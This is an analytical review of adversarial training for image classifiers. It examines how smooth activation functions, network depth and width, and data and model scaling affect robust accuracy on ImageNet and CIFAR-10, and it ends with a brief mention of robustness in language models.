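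One study examined robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. It trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack. With ReLU, robust accuracy at the end of training was 33 points higher on training images than on test images. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a constant instead of setting them to zero, so its slope also jumps at zero. With a constant of 0.5, the jump is half the size of ReLU's, and the accuracy gap shrank to 4 points. LiSHT, a smooth function with high curvature, had a gap of 45 points and a lower final test score than ReLU. A continuous slope is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to reduce overfitting.

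But a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images doesn't mean a more robust network. LeakyReLU closed the gap mainly because its robust accuracy on training images fell from 82.5% to 52.7%. On test images it scored 48.7%, slightly below ReLU's 49.5%, and the best constant, 0.3, gained less than 0.2 points. With an adjustable version of SiLU, raising the curvature twentyfold increased robust test accuracy from 45.2% to 50.6%. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished training at 24.3% and ReLU at 18.8%, but both reached about 26% at their best point during training, so in these experiments low curvature works mostly as a substitute for stopping early.

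Robust overfitting may be another reason longer training failed on ImageNet. The extra epochs lowered both the training loss and the robust accuracy on test images, which could happen no matter how good the gradients were.

We can compare the two explanations by calculating the curvature of the functions that Xie and colleagues used. Neither paper makes this comparison, so the calculation here is original. The second derivative of parametric softplus is $\alpha\,s(\alpha x)(1-s(\alpha x))$. It peaks at zero with a value of α/4, which is 2.5 for α = 10 and 0.25 for ordinary softplus. The second derivative of SiLU also peaks at zero, where it equals 0.5. For SmoothReLU, the second derivative above zero is $\alpha/(1+\alpha x)^2$, which approaches its maximum of α as x approaches zero.

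| Function | Jump in slope | Peak second derivative | Robust accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | Undefined at the kink | 33.0 |
| Parametric softplus, α = 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 38.7 |
| SmoothReLU | 0 | 400 when training starts | 40.3 |
| ELU, α = 1 | 0 | 1 | 41.1 |
| CELU, α = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 40.6 |
| SiLU | 0 | 0.5 | 42.3 |
| Softplus | 0 | 0.25 | Between 38.7 and 42.3 |

Every function in the table except ReLU has a continuous derivative, so continuity can't explain why the smooth functions' scores differ by up to 3.6 points. Curvature explains some of the difference, since scores rise as curvature falls from parametric softplus to ELU to SiLU. But softplus has half of SiLU's curvature and a lower score, and CELU does slightly worse at α = 2 than at α = 1 even though its curvature halves.

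SmoothReLU is the hardest case to explain. The network learns α for each layer, starting from 400, where the slope rises from 0 to 0.9 as the input goes from 0 to 0.0225. This makes the function almost identical to ReLU. To fit the curvature trend, α would have to fall to between 1 and 2.5 during training, but Xie and colleagues report only the starting value. If α stayed in the hundreds, the continuity explanation is also doubtful, because such a steep change in slope should make an attack step nearly as inaccurate as a real jump would. The result is good evidence that an activation function doesn't need to respond to negative inputs, but weak evidence about which properties it does need.

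Batch normalization complicates the comparison further. Parametric softplus is ordinary softplus with its input multiplied by α and its output divided by α. A BN layer before the activation function can learn a larger scale, which sharpens the bend, and later layers can undo the change in output size. The effective curvature in the trained network may therefore differ from the curvature in the formula.

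The backward-pass experiment gives the clearest reason to think curvature isn't the whole explanation. All four networks compute their outputs with ReLU, and the best still gained 3.9 points. Better weight updates also lowered the training loss, whereas in Singla and colleagues' experiments, low curvature made the training images harder to fit. On ImageNet, better gradients seem to be part of the cause. It is still unclear whether they are better because the slope is continuous or because it changes gradually enough.

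### Mixed results on smaller datasets

Xie and colleagues also found that smooth functions do not always beat ReLU. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points, GELU beat it by 0.7, and SmoothReLU also helped. But SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did much worse than ReLU, and so did ELU. Both networks also fitted the training images poorly, with training errors higher than ReLU's by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU. Xie and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 is sensitive to training settings but did not investigate further.

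Other groups trained with ten-step attacks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) found that SiLU worked best but that smoothness in general did not predict robustness. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) compared fixed functions with ones whose shape the network learns. The table shows the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, when each group replaced ReLU on CIFAR-10. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers.

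| Experiment | SiLU | GELU | Softplus | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| The same, with 500,000 extra images | +1.1 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | – | −1.4 | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Singla and colleagues, ResNet-18 | −1.7 | −0.9 | – | – |
| Dai and colleagues, ResNet-18 | +2.2 | – | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| The same, with 6 million synthetic images | +0.4 | – | −4.3 | −2.1 |
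| Dai and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | +1.5 | – | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| The same, with 6 million synthetic images | −4.2 | – | −10.1 | −8.5 |

Pang and colleagues and Singla and colleagues used PGD for these results, and the others used AutoAttack or a similar combination of attacks. No function is best in every comparison, and even SiLU's gains are far smaller than the 9.3-point gain on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues trained their ReLU baseline ten times and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. SiLU's advantage in their experiments is therefore probably real, but the small losses for GELU and softplus without extra data may be due to chance.

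The large losses in the last row disappear when the activation function is learnable. With the synthetic images, WRN-28-10 scored 49.14% with fixed softplus and 60.94% with a learnable version, compared with 59.27% for ReLU. The learned functions moved towards ReLU's shape, bending more sharply than the fixed ones but still without a kink. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lower curvature is always better, and fits somewhat better with a benefit from smoothness itself. Shape can't explain everything, though. Dai and colleagues also designed a version of SiLU with two learnable parameters, one of which shrank to zero in training. That left the same family of functions as the one-parameter version, yet the two-parameter network scored 3.0 points higher on ResNet-18.

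Training settings can easily matter more than the choice of activation function. For a larger network, Pang and colleagues found that softplus added 0.5 points under AutoAttack, while a fivefold increase in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added 5.8. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied how training settings and activation functions interact on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Smooth functions worked well only when BN's affine parameters were exempt from weight decay. Even then, ReLU did better in most cases under a standard training recipe. SiLU did better under a longer recipe that also averaged the network's weights over training.

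The sensitivity likely arises because SiLU is nearly linear close to zero. If weight decay makes BN's learned scale too small, most inputs fall in that range and the activation function adds little nonlinearity. ReLU has the same shape at every scale, so shrinking its input only shrinks its output. Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for some of the disagreement between studies that used different settings.

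The benefit may not carry over to other tasks either. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to steer a simulated car, and those with SiLU drove worse than the baseline.

### What "free" means

Xie and colleagues call the gain in robustness "free" because, compared with adversarial training that uses ReLU, it doesn't reduce clean accuracy or require more computation. But an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has 76.8% clean accuracy, 7.1 points more than the adversarially trained SiLU network, and even one-step adversarial training takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

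The claim about computation is reasonable but approximate. SiLU requires an exponential where ReLU requires only a comparison. This adds little computation next to a network's convolutions, though the paper includes no timings of the two. Xie and colleagues got their gains on ImageNet with a standard training recipe. On smaller datasets, switching to SiLU may require a new search for training settings, since replacing ReLU without changing the weight decay can make a network less robust.

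## Network capacity and the limits of scaling

The second main finding in the 2019 paper is that networks deep enough for ordinary classification are too shallow for adversarial training. In later experiments, larger networks were also usually more robust, but robustness increased slowly with size. The balance between depth and width can matter more than the total size.

### Deeper residual networks

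A residual network, or ResNet, is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, and adding blocks makes the network deeper. In ordinary training this soon stops paying off, and clean accuracy levels off at around 200 layers. Xie and Yuille trained five ResNets on adversarial images alone, using running statistics for the last 10 epochs (accuracy in percent):

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
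|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1 | 52.4 | 43.9 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 48.7 | 46.7 |

The paper gives ResNet-638's clean accuracy as 68.7% in the text and 67.2% in the results table. The figures here come from the table.

Going from 152 to 638 layers is slightly more than two doublings, so the gain per doubling of depth is

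$$\frac{46.7-42.2}{\log_2(638/152)} \approx \frac{4.5}{2.07} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

Robust accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of network depth. A straight line passes within about half a point of all five results, so there is no clear sign of a plateau. The total gain from added depth is about the same under 10 attack steps as under 2,000, which is evidence against gradient masking.

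Increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points in adversarial training, but raises accuracy by only 0.5 points in ordinary training. The gain is larger partly because the robust network has more errors to remove. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 misclassifies 57.8% of images under attack, while the ordinary one misclassifies 21.1% of clean images. The extra depth removes about 4.2% of the errors in adversarial training and 2.4% in ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore still benefits more, but by a factor of less than two when measured as a share of errors, compared with almost five in percentage points.

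The differences between neighbouring networks are too small to interpret individually. Each network has only one result, and ResNet-152's result varied between 41.9% and 43.3% when only the batch size changed. The total gain of 4.5 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

Xie and Yuille suggest that ResNet-152 underfits adversarial images, meaning that it isn't complex enough to learn them. This is plausible because a robust classifier has to correctly classify both each training image and every image within the perturbation budget around it, which may require a more complicated decision boundary than ordinary classification does. However, their evidence is accuracy on test images. Underfitting would show more directly in the training loss, which they don't report for these networks.

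### Width, resolution and the activation function

Depth is only one way to raise capacity, which is how complex a function a network can fit. In the 2020 paper, Xie and colleagues also widened ResNet-50 and gave it larger input images, using the smooth activation function SiLU throughout. They repeated some of these experiments with ReLU. Robust accuracy, in percent, was:

| Network | ReLU | SiLU | Advantage of SiLU |
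|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 42.3 | 9.3 |
| Four times wider (ResNeXt-50) | 36.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 |
| Input of 380 by 380 pixels | 36.9 | 44.1 | 7.2 |
| Three times deeper (ResNet-152) | 39.4 | 46.0 | 6.6 |
| All three changes (ResNeXt-152) | 46.3 | 51.2 | 4.9 |

Every change raised robust accuracy with both activation functions. With SiLU, every change also raised clean accuracy, which went from 69.7% in ResNet-50 to 78.2% in the largest network. Width was tested less cleanly than the other two changes, because ResNeXt splits its convolutions into parallel groups as well as adding channels. A version only twice as wide as ResNet-50 gained just 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

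It is more surprising that larger images made the networks more robust. Many researchers had expected the opposite, because a 380-by-380 image has almost three times as many pixel values as a 224-by-224 one, which gives the attacker more small changes to add up. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger images help because the stronger attacks produce harder training examples and because the network's capacity increases. They did not test these two effects separately.

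*Smooth Adversarial Training* recommends scaling depth, width and resolution together. With SiLU, the gains from scaling each one alone add up to 8.3 points, and scaling all three together gains 8.9. With ReLU, the corresponding figures are 14.0 and 13.3. The effects are therefore roughly additive, with little sign that each change makes the others more useful.

SiLU's advantage over ReLU falls from 9.3 points in ResNet-50 to 4.9 in the largest network. It also shrinks as a share of ReLU's errors, from about 14% to 9%, so the decline is not just due to larger networks having fewer errors left to remove. Capacity and smoothness seem to be partial substitutes, although nobody has shown why. Perhaps a larger network can fit adversarial images reasonably well even with poor gradients.

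Xie and colleagues say that scaling seems less effective than replacing ReLU. That is true of each of the three scaling changes on its own, since none brings a ReLU network up to the 42.3% that ResNet-50 reaches with SiLU. Together, the three changes bring a ReLU network to 46.3%, but they require much more computation. Replacing ReLU takes little extra computation, so it is still the obvious first step at any of these sizes.

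### The EfficientNet-L1 record

The 2020 paper's best result comes from EfficientNet, a family of networks whose designers used an automated search to choose how depth, width and resolution should grow together. Robust accuracy rose from 37.6% in the smallest member, EfficientNet-B0, to 57.0% in EfficientNet-B7 and 58.0% in the larger EfficientNet-L1. With further changes to training, EfficientNet-L1 reached 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% robust accuracy against PGD-200.

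The previous best model, from Qin and colleagues (2019), had 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy. It would be easy to credit smooth activation functions with the improvement of 11.6 points, but the earlier model was a ResNet-152 that already used one, softplus. The intermediate results in the 2020 paper allow a rough separation of the causes:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
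| Qin and colleagues: ResNet-152, softplus | 72.7 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-152, SiLU | 73.9 | 46.0 |
| EfficientNet-L1, SiLU | 80.5 | 58.0 |
| EfficientNet-L1, SiLU, improved training | 82.2 | 58.6 |

At the same depth, the new recipe with SiLU is one point less robust than the old model. Changing the network then adds 12.0 points, and improving the training adds 0.6. Xie and colleagues attribute the record to both a better activation function and a stronger network, but almost all of the gain seems to have come from the network. Qin and colleagues used a different training method, which encourages the loss to be linear near each image, so the same-depth comparison isn't a fair test of SiLU against softplus. SiLU may have made up for a recipe that used less compute, with only one attack step.

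The improved training used weaker weight decay, more regularization and data augmentation, twice as many epochs, early stopping and weight averaging. It improved clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained EfficientNet-L1 with the same improvements has 84.1% clean accuracy, only 1.9 points above the adversarially trained one. For ResNet-50 the difference is 7.1 points, so adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less in the large network.

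### How to divide depth and width

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the claim that larger networks are more robust, but the gains are modest. Gowal and colleagues trained 12 wide residual networks with between 28 and 46 layers. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8% for WRN-28-10 (28 layers, with a width multiplier of 10) to 53.2% for WRN-46-20. With 500,000 extra images, it rose from 58.4% to 61.1%.

They also found that adding depth can help more than adding width. WRN-46-15 takes about as long to train as the shallower, wider WRN-28-20 but scored 1.0 points higher, or 0.7 with the extra images. These differences are fairly small, though larger than the typical variation between their baseline runs.

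Huang and colleagues studied much more thoroughly how to divide depth and width among a network's three stages. They trained 343 networks that differed in depth and 512 that differed in width, varying each stage separately. Neither total depth nor total width correlated strongly with robust accuracy. For any given amount of computation, robustness varied considerably with where the blocks and channels were placed. The best networks had relatively few of both in the last stage.

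Next, they held computation fixed and traded width for depth. They measured depth as the total number of blocks and width as the sum of the three stages' width multipliers. Robust accuracy rose until depth made up about 70% of the total of the two, then fell rapidly. By this measure, the standard networks are much too wide. WRN-28-10 has four blocks and a multiplier of 10 in each stage, so depth makes up 12/(12 + 30), or 29%, of its total. For WRN-70-16, the figure is 41%.

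This helps to explain why enlarging the standard design without changing its proportions achieves so little. In their experiments, WRN-70-16 has over seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.1 points higher (52.8% against 51.7%). Their own 19-million-parameter network, which combines the better proportions with a redesigned block, scored 54.4%, higher than WRN-70-16, which is 14 times its size.

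The rapid fall beyond 70% doesn't contradict the 2019 result, because Huang and colleagues had to make their networks narrower to offset the computation added by extra depth, while Xie and Yuille added layers and let the total computation grow. The 2019 experiment shows that more depth helps when computation is not limited, but not that a 638-layer ResNet is a good use of that computation. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a better-proportioned network could do as well with less computation.

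### Giant models and web-scale data

Cihang Xie's later group at UC Santa Cruz scaled adversarial training much further. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method for training giant models with a manageable amount of computation. The group used it to train vision transformers with up to one billion parameters, compared with about 200 million in the largest earlier robust models. Their largest dataset, DataComp-1B, contains about 1.3 billion images from the web, a thousand times as many as ImageNet.

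AdvXL saves computation by training in two stages. The first is long but needs little computation per image, because by default the images are only 112 by 112 pixels and the attack takes one step. The second, shorter stage uses full-size images and a three-step attack, which take more computation. In a test with a smaller transformer on ImageNet, using small images in the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. Strengthening the attack in the first stage made practically no difference.

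Images from the web have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL trains on the captions. A fixed text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the image network is trained to produce a matching vector from the image. The attacker changes the image to make the match worse. To classify an image, the model compares the image's vector with the vectors for the class names.

AdvXL's best model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4, 11.4 points above the previous record. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, according to Wang and colleagues' code repository. EfficientNet-L1 scored 58.6% at the same ε, but only against PGD, a weaker attack, so the real gap is probably larger than 12.4 points. AdvXL's model also set records against two kinds of attack it had not trained on, which limit the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel value.

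This is the best evidence that adversarial training continues to benefit from scale well beyond the sizes tested in 2019 and 2020. It is weaker evidence about capacity in particular, because the record-setting model differs from earlier ones in architecture and training data as well as size. The record is also no evidence of how batch normalization or ReLU would perform at this scale, since vision transformers have no batch normalization and normally use GELU.

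More data does not guarantee a similar gain. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use synthetic images on ImageNet brought only limited improvements. When they scaled up both the models and the synthetic data, the training loss oscillated and the networks overfitted, so they had to adjust the training.

### Scaling laws and the ceiling on CIFAR-10

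A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how performance changes with size. If robust accuracy kept rising by 2.2 points per doubling of depth, a ResNet would need about 15 more doublings beyond 638 layers, to roughly 18 million layers, to match the 78.9% clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-152. Five networks are too few to establish that the gain per doubling would stay constant. Caballero and colleagues (2022) fitted a more flexible scaling law to the same depth data and extrapolated it, but they had no new networks of this kind to test it on.

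Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had much more data to fit. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. In its simplest form, their law for the loss is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. Doubling $N$ shrinks the second term by a fixed proportion, so each doubling helps less than the last. No amount of scaling can remove $E$. The full version adds terms for the quality of the synthetic images.

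According to the fitted law, a given amount of computation produces the most robust model when model size and data are increased at about the same rate. The previous best model, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was therefore too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Without enough data, a smaller network can be more robust, which qualifies the advice to use larger ones.

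With a larger budget, their best network reached 73.7%. In April 2026, it was still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. It is a WRN-94-16 with SiLU, so the leading model there also uses a smooth activation function. The second-place model adds an operation to the same network and scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers this to 73.1%, so even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness.

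The law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance, which is also about 90%, would take around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. The best network used a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. The exact figures are very uncertain, but scaling current methods would be impractical even if they were off by a large factor.

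To find out why there might be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. In some of them, the attack had produced a recognizable object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

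If people could correctly classify all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is interesting but could easily be a coincidence. All three people were members of the research team, and the images they saw were designed to fool the network rather than people. The study also used small images and a budget of ε = 8, and it is unclear how common invalid images are on ImageNet at ε = 4.

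Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Part of the gap between current models and perfect robustness therefore comes from a flaw in the test, which assumes that an image keeps its label whenever every pixel value stays within the budget. Most of the gap remains, since 1,902 of the network's errors were on images that still counted as valid.

### Language models

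Howe and colleagues (2024), who cite the 2019 depth result, studied whether larger language models are also harder to attack. They found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had been trained to resist attacks. This neither replicates nor contradicts Xie and Yuille's finding, because the attacks change text instead of pixel values, the models are transformers instead of ResNets, and the 2019 claim covered only adversarially trained networks.
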